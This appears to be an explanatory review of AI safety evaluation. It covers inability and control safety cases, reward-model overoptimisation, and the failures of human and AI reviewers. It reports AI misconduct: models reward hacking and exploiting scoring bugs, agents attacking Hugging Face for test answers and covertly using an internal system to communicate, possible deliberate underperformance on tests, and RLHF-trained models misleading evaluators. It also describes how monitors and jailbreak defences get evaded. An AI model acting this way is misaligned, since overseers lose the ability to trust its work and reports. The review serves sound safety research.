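The third premise obscures how much harder it is to show that a system lacks an ability than to show that it has one. A single success demonstrates the ability, but to show its absence a developer has to rule out every way the system might have succeeded. A capable model might even fail on purpose if it recognises a test. The argument therefore depends heavily on the fourth premise, and Clymer and colleagues admit that researchers do not understand well when fine-tuning can be trusted.

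Anthropic's work on AES shows how a test can go wrong without any deception. In the first runs, Claude would not engage with the problem and declared that there was nothing easy to find. An evaluator who stopped there would have recorded that Claude could not do the task. A researcher then told the model to look for genuinely new ideas and, over several days, repeated that the aim was a hard result worth publishing. Those runs produced the faster attack, although the researcher's encouragement included no cryptographic guidance.

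The fifth and sixth premises concern the time after the test. A model can gain abilities from scaffolding, which is software that gives it tools, memory or a way to divide up work. Red teams will not find the best scaffolding for every task, and users have months to look for it. Clymer and colleagues therefore want a margin of safety, which a developer should measure by testing easier versions of each dangerous task. A model that manages only a simplified break-in with hints is still some way from being able to attack a real company, but one that narrowly fails the full task may succeed with the next improvement in scaffolding.

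They rate this kind of argument as strong and practical but give it the lowest grade for scalability. A system able to automate half of all cognitive work would likely have some of the dangerous abilities on the list. Unusually for a safety layer, the argument stops working when developers achieve their own goal of building more capable systems.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

The best-known example of such a protection expiring came on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's policy requires stricter safeguards as models become more capable. One trigger for ASL-3 is a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had been able to argue that every earlier model fell short of this threshold. Anthropic said it had not established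 that Claude Opus 4 had crossed it, but could no longer rule that out.

In one of the trials behind the decision, Anthropic asked people to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored about 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored about 63%. The difference was too large to comfortably claim that the model was unable to help with such a task. The result doesn't show that any participant could have made a weapon, since a written plan leaves out the laboratory work.

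Two kinds of protection replaced the argument. Classifiers like those Sharma and colleagues had developed screened conversations for help with such weapons. More than 100 security controls made the model harder to steal, which mattered because a thief could run it without the classifiers. Both protections existed in some form before Anthropic needed them, and the paper on the classifiers had appeared about four months earlier.

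Because the company acted while still in doubt, it may have imposed safeguards on a model that did not need them. The alternative was to wait for convincing proof that the model was dangerous, which might have been an actual attack. A boiler's owner can read its capacity from a nameplate and wait until the planned change reaches it. When the measurement is uncertain, a sensible trigger is below the threshold by at least the size of the uncertainty.

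### Google DeepMind's scheming case

In the same month, Google DeepMind published an inability argument about a different danger. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. Mary Phuong and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, argued that current models could not do it well enough to cause severe harm. In outline:

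1. To cause severe harm when Google uses it internally, a misaligned model would need stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. It would also need at least basic situational awareness, meaning the ability to reason about itself and the setting it runs in.
2. The model lacks at least one of these.
3. The model therefore could not cause severe harm, even if it was misaligned.

Five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness supported the second step. The argument works even if one of the two abilities turns out to be present.

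For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months looking for ways the safety case could be wrong as applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro. They praised DeepMind for publishing its reasoning and tests, and for listing some of the weaknesses itself. Their most serious objections concern the first step of the safety case.

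DeepMind set the stealth threshold at the top of the human range, arguing that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph supporting this claim and offered counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, people with access to an important system caused the damage without hiding anything, and the usual checks failed to prevent it.

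The reviewers define severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, and Knight Capital's loss was less than half the financial threshold. Both events were also accidents, and an employee who wanted to cause one would have needed some concealment to get a harmful change past colleagues. But CrowdStrike shows that one approved change can cause severe harm, and a saboteur whose change looks like an honest mistake needs much less than top human-level stealth.

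The threshold for situational awareness has even weaker support. DeepMind cited two works to show that a scheming model would need at least a basic level of it. According to the reviewers, those works support only the claim that situational awareness is relevant to safety and comes in degrees, which does not establish a minimum level.

DeepMind's reasoning about employees also assumes that AI systems face oversight comparable to that of employees, but its paper does not specify what that oversight consists of. Barrett and colleagues object that AI systems can work faster and on a larger scale than employees, that copies of one model may all make the same mistake, and that they may produce more than people can realistically review. Reviewers also get tired and learn to trust the machine. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant one laboratory or all of Google, which has about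 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use.

This objection affects the type of argument as well as its strength, because an argument that seemed to be about a model's inability is partly about the quality of supervision. The amount of stealth a model needs depends on how closely people are watching, and if nobody is watching it needs none. If a company gives its models ten times as much work and keeps the same number of reviewers, each piece of work gets a tenth of the attention. A model then needs less stealth to get something past the reviewers, even if it is no stealthier than before.

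For the second step, the reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities on the tasks DeepMind had designed. They judged that the tests only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use, partly because DeepMind had not shown that the model was performing as well as it could.

DeepMind also left it unclear when its safety case would expire. It expected the case to cover immediate successors for about four months, but named no measurable sign that the case no longer held. Meanwhile, it was working to improve some of the abilities that the case relied on its models lacking. An agent that understands its situation is more useful, and stealth draws on planning and creativity, which customers also want. The reviewers asked DeepMind to state explicitly what observed behaviour would invalidate the argument.

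They judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, though they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as research. If it was research, the criticism of missing engineering documents is harsh. The problems with the threshold and the assumed oversight matter either way, because anyone who reuses the template would have the same problems.

### What replaces the argument

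Inability arguments seem to lapse one danger at a time. In early 2025, Transformer's article *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quoted Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, predicting that these arguments would "fail over the next year". Anthropic's argument about weapons lapsed within months, but DeepMind was still making one about scheming in May 2025. A developer may therefore need several kinds of argument at once for the same model.

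Clymer and colleagues expect that as systems grow stronger, developers will argue for their safety first from inability, then from control, then from trustworthiness, and finally from deference. They illustrate these arguments with reasons a robber will not steal a diamond. The robber might be an infant (inability), be in jail (control), or be someone who does not steal (trustworthiness). In the deference case, the head of a security firm vouches that the diamond is safe. For AI, that expert would itself be an AI system.

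Control is the most readily available option, and Anthropic's classifiers are an example. But a control argument still includes an inability claim, since the developer has to show that neither users nor the AI can evade the safeguards. To test this, Redwood has a red team act as a hostile AI and look for strategies that defeat them. The safety margin is the gap between the best strategy the red team finds and the best one the AI could find. That gap is likely to close as the AI gets better at planning than the red team. Control is therefore likely to work only for a time, and how long depends on the quality of the red team.

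An argument that a system is trustworthy would not fail in this way, because it does not depend on the system being weak. But trustworthiness is hard to show. A model that behaves well in every test may meet something in use that no test resembled, or may behave well only until it has a good opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues think that ruling this out will probably take fundamental research advances. Deferring to an AI adviser first requires the same evidence about the adviser.

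*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) points out that by the time developers have to rely on the harder arguments, the systems will probably be more dangerous, so the least mature methods will be used when the stakes are highest. In early 2025, Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer that the field was "not at all" ready. The article also described tests of countermeasures as still rudimentary.

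Developers have since begun to combine different kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, covers experience with earlier models, monitoring of the training process, and specific abilities such as keeping secrets and reasoning in ways that people cannot follow. Narrow claims of inability can still be useful in such a combination, provided that the overall case still holds when one of them fails. No single argument is ready to replace them. Of the sixteen arguments that Clymer and colleagues rated in 2024, none earned full marks for all three of practicality, strength and scalability.

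## Safety measures that are optimised against

A developer's case that an AI system is safe depends on measurements, such as how often the system gives a harmful answer. Developers also train systems to score well on such measurements, which can make the measurements less reliable.

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people want. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) gives the examples of user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and passing automated tests as a proxy for working code. According to Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described the problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy.

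### Errors that a search can find

Every proxy makes mistakes, and how much harm they do depends on how people use the proxy. Suppose a scorer gives the highest possible score to one bad answer in every 1,000 and judges the rest correctly. Someone who picks an answer at random gets a bad one 0.1% of the time. If a developer uses the same scorer to choose the best of 1,000 answers, the chance of ending up with a bad one is 63%. With 5,000 answers, it is 99%.

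Reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, is also a search for such behaviour. If an error in the scorer gives a behaviour a high score, training reinforces that behaviour, even if the system does not intend to exploit the error.

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four forms of Goodhart's law in 2018, which the length of an answer can illustrate:

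- **Regressional:** the score contains random noise, so the highest scores are partly luck.
- **Extremal:** longer answers are better within the usual range, but not when they run to ten pages.
- **Causal:** well-informed answers tend to be long, but padding an answer adds no information.
- **Adversarial:** the system deliberately manipulates the scorer.

### Choosing the best of n answers

The standard experiment on this problem comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer, and developers use its scores to train chatbots. Finding where those scores go wrong would normally take a great many human judgements, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of the humans. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and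 the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised answers against a small model, the proxy, and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

In the simplest method, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the best. One question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a confused answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. Single questions are noisy, and at 30,000 answers the gold score for this one had recovered. Averaged over many questions, the gold score followed a smooth curve:

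R = d(α − βd)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting model, α is how fast quality improves at first, and β is how fast the proxy's errors eat into that gain. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the starting model would ordinarily write. To calculate the KL divergence, take an answer from the optimised system and work out how many times likelier that system is to give it than the starting model. The average logarithm of this ratio is the divergence, which is zero if the two systems behave identically. For the best of n answers it depends only on n:

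KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The curve's two landmarks follow from multiplying out the formula:

1. R = αd − βd², so the slope of the curve is α − 2βd.
2. The slope is zero at d = α/2β. This is the peak, after which more searching makes the answers worse.
3. R itself is zero at d = 0 and again at d = α/β, twice as far out as the peak. There, the chosen answers are no better than the starting model's.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at d = 2 and disappears at d = 4.

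| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | d | Gain in true quality, R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

Choosing among ten answers brings 83% of the possible gain. Past 147 answers, quality falls while the proxy's score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only the proxy would think quality was still improving. This failure is predictable. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

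For reinforcement learning, the best fit was R = d(α − β ln d), which peaks at about 37% of the distance at which the gain disappears. Reinforcement learning also moves the model much further from its starting point for the same improvement, so distances are not comparable between the two methods. Leaving out the reward model does not solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train directly on people's preferences.

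### What larger models changed

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality peaked later and higher. In the worked example, halving β would move the peak from 147 answers to 24 million and double its height. In practice, β fell gradually, roughly in line with the logarithm of the reward model's size. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

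Making a reward model larger is not enough to make it resist exploitation. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers in which one answer was good and the other exploited a known weakness. On average, the models scored the good answer higher in 68 to 84% of pairs, and one with 20 billion parameters did worse in most categories than another with 3 billion. These models differed in family and training as well as size, so the result is compatible with the smooth trend Gao and colleagues found when they varied only size.

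Gao and colleagues also varied the size of the model that wrote the answers. Quality peaked at almost the same distance for both sizes they tried, although they had expected the larger model to exploit the proxy sooner. In this experiment, the proxy broke down because of the amount of searching rather than the capability of the model being optimised. But two sizes are limited evidence, and both models were far too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately. They warn that their curves may no longer hold once models can do so.

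### An abrupt shift in a traffic simulation

In another experiment from 2022, greater capability did make the proxy fail. Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt trained agents in four simulated settings: controlling traffic, responding to a pandemic, regulating a patient's blood sugar and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They gave each agent a slightly wrong goal, the proxy, and separately measured how well it met the true one. They varied capability by changing the size of the agent's neural network, the precision of its actions, the noise in its observations and the length of its training. More capable agents often scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true goal.

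In some cases the change was abrupt. In one task, agents controlled a car merging onto a busy highway. The true goal was a short average journey time, and the proxy was a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged normally, but above a certain network size, they stopped the car on the ramp. If merging slows ten cars to 25 miles an hour, for example, the average speed is 25. If one car stops and the other nine do 30, the average is 27. The proxy improved, but the average journey time increased because the stopped car never arrived.

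Tests on the smaller networks would have given no hint of this. Researchers dispute whether apparent jumps in ability often result from the choice of measure, but here the agent visibly switched strategy. The experiment also comes unusually close to meeting all four conditions for saying that capability outgrew something. The proxy had worked with weaker agents, nobody altered it, and the researchers changed only the agent's capability. However, the proxy was the agent's training goal rather than a safety layer, and the experiment took place in a simulation.

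### Reward hacking in recent models

When a system earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend, researchers call it reward hacking or specification gaming. Most early cases were found by accident. In one, a boat in a racing game circled endlessly to collect bonus items and never finished the race. In mid-2025, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described models that exploited bugs in scoring code, even though they disavowed cheating when asked. On one task that Rogero quotes from METR, a model cheated in 80% of attempts. The rate did not change when the prompt included "Please do not cheat", and it rose to 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods the designer likely intended.

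The worst cases have become more serious. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and test sets, apparently to find the answers to a test. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models had by then been exploiting an internal software management system for over two months, and OpenAI noticed only when this caused a crash. OpenAI removed their access and fixed the flaws, but within days the agents found another way to use the system to communicate.

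In a 2024 experiment, models trained on increasingly easy ways to cheat went on to rewrite their own reward function in under 1% of cases. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) discusses this experiment and leaves open whether models would behave this way under natural conditions. The Hugging Face attack was not part of an experiment on cheating, so it is stronger evidence that such behaviour can arise without researchers trying to produce it.

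It is less clear whether more capable models hack more often, partly because studies compare different things. The evidence that reinforcement learning encourages hacking is fairly consistent. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Hacking rose by 32 to 170%, and by much more in coding tasks than in others. Some of the rise came from greater ability, since the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough in a task to cheat. Letting a model reason for longer raised the rate only slightly. Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) made a similar comparison within one model family, and the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) gives the hacking rates as 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for a version with added reinforcement learning.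 The survey declines to infer any general effect of scale from such figures.

Studies conflict on whether stronger models game tests more than weaker ones do on the same tasks. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build 30 programs, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Nearly all the agents did extremely well on the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden results was smaller for stronger models. Part of that gap is probably weak engineering, although one agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that simply memorised the test inputs. Rogero cites two other studies, one by the software company Cursor and the other *ImpossibleBench*, in which stronger models generally cheated more. The exceptions were GPT models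 in the Cursor study and Claude models in *ImpossibleBench*.

The difficulty of the task may explain much of the conflict. A stronger model can do more tasks honestly, so it needs to cheat less often, but the tasks in ImpossibleBench can't be passed honestly. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), hacking rose with difficulty for most of the five models tested. In SpecBench, the gap among the worst runs grew by about 27 percentage points with every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. People also give harder tasks to better models, which could keep the hacking rate up even as models get better at any particular task.

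The newest figures suggest that a developer's choices matter at least as much as capability. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI security company, puts the hacking rate at 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and says the test runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store failed by deleting a file that another team was using. GPT-6.2 Astra is among the most capable models available, so a model can be highly capable without hacking often on ordinary tasks.

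These rates depend heavily on how the instructions are worded. In Hoang (2026), *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, GPT-6 Astra used a chess program in all 20 runs when told that a test would measure its ability to play chess. When the instructions defined "your own ability" as the model's own reasoning, it used one in none of five runs. Some behaviour that tests record as cheating may therefore come from a reasonable reading of an unclear instruction. Low rates are also limited evidence of safety, because an average over ordinary tasks reveals little about how far a model will go when it is stuck on a hard one.

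### Attackers who adapt

People who attack a filter also search for its errors. Researchers often test a defence against a fixed collection of known attacks. If it stops 98 out of 100, they report that 2% succeed. But an attacker who can try all 100 will find the two that work and use only those, and may then create variations on them. The 2% is therefore a poor measure of what a persistent attacker can achieve. Nasr and colleagues reported in October 2025 that adaptive attackers got past most of the published defences they tested, although those defences had looked strong in their original tests.

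An average attack success rate can be misleading, as figures from Gray Swan's public competitions show. In one set, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to get past the safeguards of 26 models, and 2.8% of attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, succeeded at all, with an average of 133 successes each. The average was more than 1,200 attempts per person, so if every attempt had an equal and independent chance of success, almost everyone with a typical number of attempts would have succeeded at least once. A small group had evidently found methods that worked and kept using them.

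Training can also act as an adaptive attacker. A developer may use a monitor to detect cheating during training and lower the model's score whenever the monitor finds some. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, explain that this can teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses, so a monitor that works early in training may stop working later. Their alternative directs what the model learns from detected cheating into a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In their experiments, this also prevented some cheating the monitor had missed, but they used only small models and simple monitors.

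### When more optimisation does not break a proxy

Goodhart's law is often taken to mean that enough optimisation will ruin any proxy, which is too strong. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, and both follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of score then brings, on average, this much extra quality:

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

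If the two variances are equal, each one-point increase in score comes with a half-point increase in quality, so the score overstates the improvement. But quality never falls, however hard anyone optimises the score.

The result changes if the error can occasionally be enormous. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are rare but not negligible, as with personal wealth, and light-tailed if they are vanishingly rare, as with height. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of optimising a proxy depends critically on the tail of its error. As *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises, more optimisation continues to help if true quality has a heavier tail than the error. As the error's tail grows heavier, more optimisation becomes useless and then harmful, because the highest scores come mostly from huge errors.

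These results assumed that error and quality were independent, which is doubtful for a learned scorer. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) dropped that assumption. It found that dependence does not change the kind of effect when error and quality both have light tails, and gave an example of harmful over-optimisation when the error has a heavy tail. Ordinary testing seldom produces extreme errors, so a developer may not know whether a scorer's error has a light or heavy tail.

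A proxy can also stay reliable under heavy optimisation if it has no errors to exploit. A mathematical proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so searching longer for a proof does no harm, provided the checker has no bugs and the theorem is stated correctly. Few things people want from an AI system can be checked this exactly.

With an imperfect proxy, developers can stop training before quality peaks. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, penalising distance from the starting model had about the same effect as stopping early. Developers can also retrain the reward model on fresh judgements during training. If α and β stay constant, splitting a total distance d into k rounds adds βd ln k to the final quality. With β = 0.25 and d = 4, four rounds would add about 1.4 points. The formula cannot hold for unlimited rounds, and new judgements correct only the errors that the judges notice.

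Knowing when to stop optimising requires a better measure that the system is not being trained on. Gao and colleagues used a gold scorer, and Zhao and colleagues used hidden tests. For most real work, the better measure is careful human judgement, but that is expensive, which is why Gao and colleagues used a gold scorer instead.

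## Reviewers who understand less than what they review

Human reviewers can correct a faulty score only if they can tell good work from bad, have enough time and stay alert. Engineers learned how easily those conditions fail when they automated factories and aircraft, decades before anyone supervised a language model. In AI, the usual worry is a capability gap, the difference in ability between an overseer and the system it oversees. But reviewers have also failed without such a gap, so the cause of each failure needs to be checked.

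### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines the work that remains for people in automated industrial plants. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machinery and take over when it fails.

Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without practice. After a long spell of only watching, a former expert may control the plant like a beginner, making the process swing around its target instead of moving it smoothly to a new setting. Yet the plant usually needs a human when something has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than normal. The operator also needs to know what state the process is in. Manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who must step in within seconds has no time for that. Boeing relied on such a sudden takeover when it assumed that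 pilots would quickly correct MCAS.

Watching a machine is also harder than it looks. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happened. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log helps little, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A good automatic controller can even hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large.

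Bainbridge's most serious objection is that a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. If human judgement was not good enough to make a decision, it is unclear why it should be good enough to overrule one. She calls checking an "impossible task", which is too strong where checking is easier than deciding. For example, an operator can see that a tank is overflowing without knowing the best valve settings.

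She suggests shutting the process down automatically where that is cheap and simple. Elsewhere, operators could control the plant by hand for part of each shift or practise on a simulator. If they have to check the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace they can follow, even if this is less efficient. These remedies cost money or reduce performance, and the need for them grows as automation becomes more successful, so the systems that rarely need a human may require the most operator training.

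### Better automation and less prepared operators

Mica Endsley, who studies how people keep track of complex situations, reviewed four decades of research on how people work with automation in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). She described an "automation conundrum" in which operators know less about what is happening, and are less able to take over, as automation becomes more reliable. *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), a press release on her paper, lists complacency, excessive trust and boredom among the causes, and all three get worse as the automation improves.

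Better automation can still make a system safer overall, even with the conundrum. Suppose a machine fails 10 times in 10,000 operations and its operator catches 90% of the failures, so one gets through. An improved machine fails only once in 10,000 operations, but its operator has lost the habit of checking and catches only 20% of failures, so 0.8 get through on average. The machine is ten times as reliable, but the system is only slightly safer. The danger is that managers still expect the operator to catch 90% of failures.

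Reviewers' skills may also fade over years. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, raises the question of when a lawyer who only reviews AI-drafted contracts would lose the ability to notice a strategic omission, but it gives no data on such a loss among lawyers. Its stronger evidence comes from flight simulators, where professional pilots in some scenarios made errors about 55% of the time when an automated aid misled them, even though they had the information to check it.

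### Approving commands by habit

Anthropic has measured how attentively people review the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent used to ask the user's permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93% of these requests, and in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) it put the figure at 97%.

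A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading. If 97% of the commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. Users rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans, which suggests that they look closely at some decisions, although a plan also contains more to disagree with than a single command does. But 62% of users had at some point switched off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

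An experiment gives more direct evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which suggests that inattention was a large part of the problem. However, the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful.

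Anthropic responded by taking most of these decisions away from users. In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a setting in which a classifier checks the agent's riskier actions, and in August the company made it the default on several subscription plans. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. In the experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, regardless of session length.

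Anthropic has a commercial interest in interrupting its customers less, and it compared the classifier with distracted reviewers. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic called the new mode "arguably a regression" for people who carefully check every action, and it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

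A more capable agent does more work and makes more requests, so users have less attention for each one. Growing capability has therefore plausibly weakened user review as a safety layer. But there are no figures on how well users reviewed requests when agents were weaker, so it remains unproven that the layer once worked.

### Training that made wrong answers convincing

Attentive reviewers can also be misled. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that rewards a model for answers people are likely to approve.

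In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which option was correct. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run their own tests. In both tasks, the researchers paid more for correct judgements.

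| Task | Training reward | Evaluators' error rate before training | After training | Change in share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Learned from judgements of similar answers | 42.9% | 58.5% | +24.1 points |
| Questions | Learned from general chatbot preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | +23.5 points |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | +18.3 points |

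The models hardly improved at the tasks, but evaluators approved their answers more often. With two options, an error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance. The trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence to support wrong answers. Their programs became harder to read and were more likely to pass evaluators' tests despite containing mistakes. The reward for programs explains this last result. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded models for passing the two simplest tests available.

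The models had only 7 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how often current models mislead people. The evaluators also worked under time limits. People without a time limit produced the answer key, so humans were capable of judging the questions. Since the models barely improved at the tasks, a growing gap in task ability can't explain why the evaluators got worse. Instead, training led the models to make errors that hurried people miss, just as training against a reward model exploits that model's errors.

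Convincing errors are difficult to detect. Wen and colleagues tried a probe of internal activity that had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it. The probe did no better than chance on errors that ordinary RLHF had produced. A detector that works on deliberately trained deception may therefore miss convincing errors that arise from ordinary training.

### Judging research proposals

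More time helps less when experts disagree about what good work looks like. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research, an ability they would need to run such research.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Safety researchers scored them individually, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps only the 92 comparisons in which a researcher felt strongly confident and rated one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

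The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference in 60% of proposal pairs. Baig and colleagues estimated that other human researchers would agree in 77%. They calculated this figure by picking a score for each proposal from researchers in the other discussion pair, because few people had scored both proposals in every pair. A more usual comparison gave 83% but covered only 50 of the proposal pairs.

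The human advantage is fairly clear, but the ranking of the models is not. Random guessing would match at least 55 of the 92 preferences (60%) about 4% of the time, and at least one of a dozen random guessers would reach that score more than a third of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Their strength on those tests did not visibly carry over to this task, but 92 pairs are too few to detect a small difference.

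A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that *TASTE* gave neither side a fair chance, because the researchers seemed to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable used little computation and could not search the web. More fundamentally, the benchmark measures agreement with experts, so it cannot identify a reviewer with better judgement than theirs. Such a reviewer would lose marks whenever the experts were wrong.

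One way around this is to choose work that doesn't depend on such judgement. Anthropic has built automated researchers that try to fix failures in AI models, and an objective benchmark measures whether each fix works. That approach excludes research whose value no benchmark can measure.

### When the reviewer lacks evidence or instructions

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) shows that AI monitors can also fail at a task well within their ability. Nine language models monitored a simulated service that several customers shared. When a customer asked for a personal detail, the monitor had to block the reply if it contained another customer's data.

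Some leaks leave no sign in the reply. If a customer's blood group is A+ and the service gives it as O+, a monitor that sees only the reply has no reason for suspicion. Other leaks are obvious, such as "your delivery address is O+". Xu scored each monitor by averaging the share of leaks it blocked and the share of clean replies it let through, so a monitor that guesses scores 50%. If a fraction v of the leaks is obvious and the rest look exactly like clean replies, then:

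best possible score = (1 + v)/2

A monitor reaches this score by blocking only the obvious leaks, which catches a fraction v of all leaks and lets every clean reply through. Blocking more replies at random would catch some hidden leaks but stop clean replies at the same rate, so the average would stay the same. If 40% of leaks are obvious, the best possible score is 70%.

When all the leaks were hidden, the models scored about 50%, the best possible score. When all the leaks were obvious, the models averaged only 60.9%, while a 20-line program scored 100%. Xu found no sign that more capable models did better, though only a strong relationship would show up in a sample of nine. Adding an instruction to check whether the value was the right kind for the field raised the average of seven models from 58.9% to 83.8%.

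Xu checked for hidden leaks by running the same request again with another customer's data changed. If the reply changed too, it must have depended on that data. Some monitors also received a rule to compare the two values.

| Evidence the monitor received | Average score without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The reply alone | 50.5% | 50.4%, when told to imagine a second run |
| The reply and a real second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
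| The reply and the customer's true data (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

These results are a reason not to assume that a review failed because the reviewer was less capable than the system under review. The simulated service was not outwitting its monitors. Greater capability would not have helped a monitor whose evidence contained no sign of a leak, and fairly weak models did well once they had the right evidence and a clear rule. Scaling laws for oversight relate an overseer's success to the capability gap, so they could be misleading if their data include failures like these.

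Capability may still matter. The monitors included older models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the extra instruction did not explain 16 points of the shortfall on obvious leaks. The remedy's effect also varied by model on a second task, detecting whether an assistant changes its verdict to suit the user's opinion. With a second run and a rule, the monitors averaged 83.9% on this task, but one stayed at 50%.

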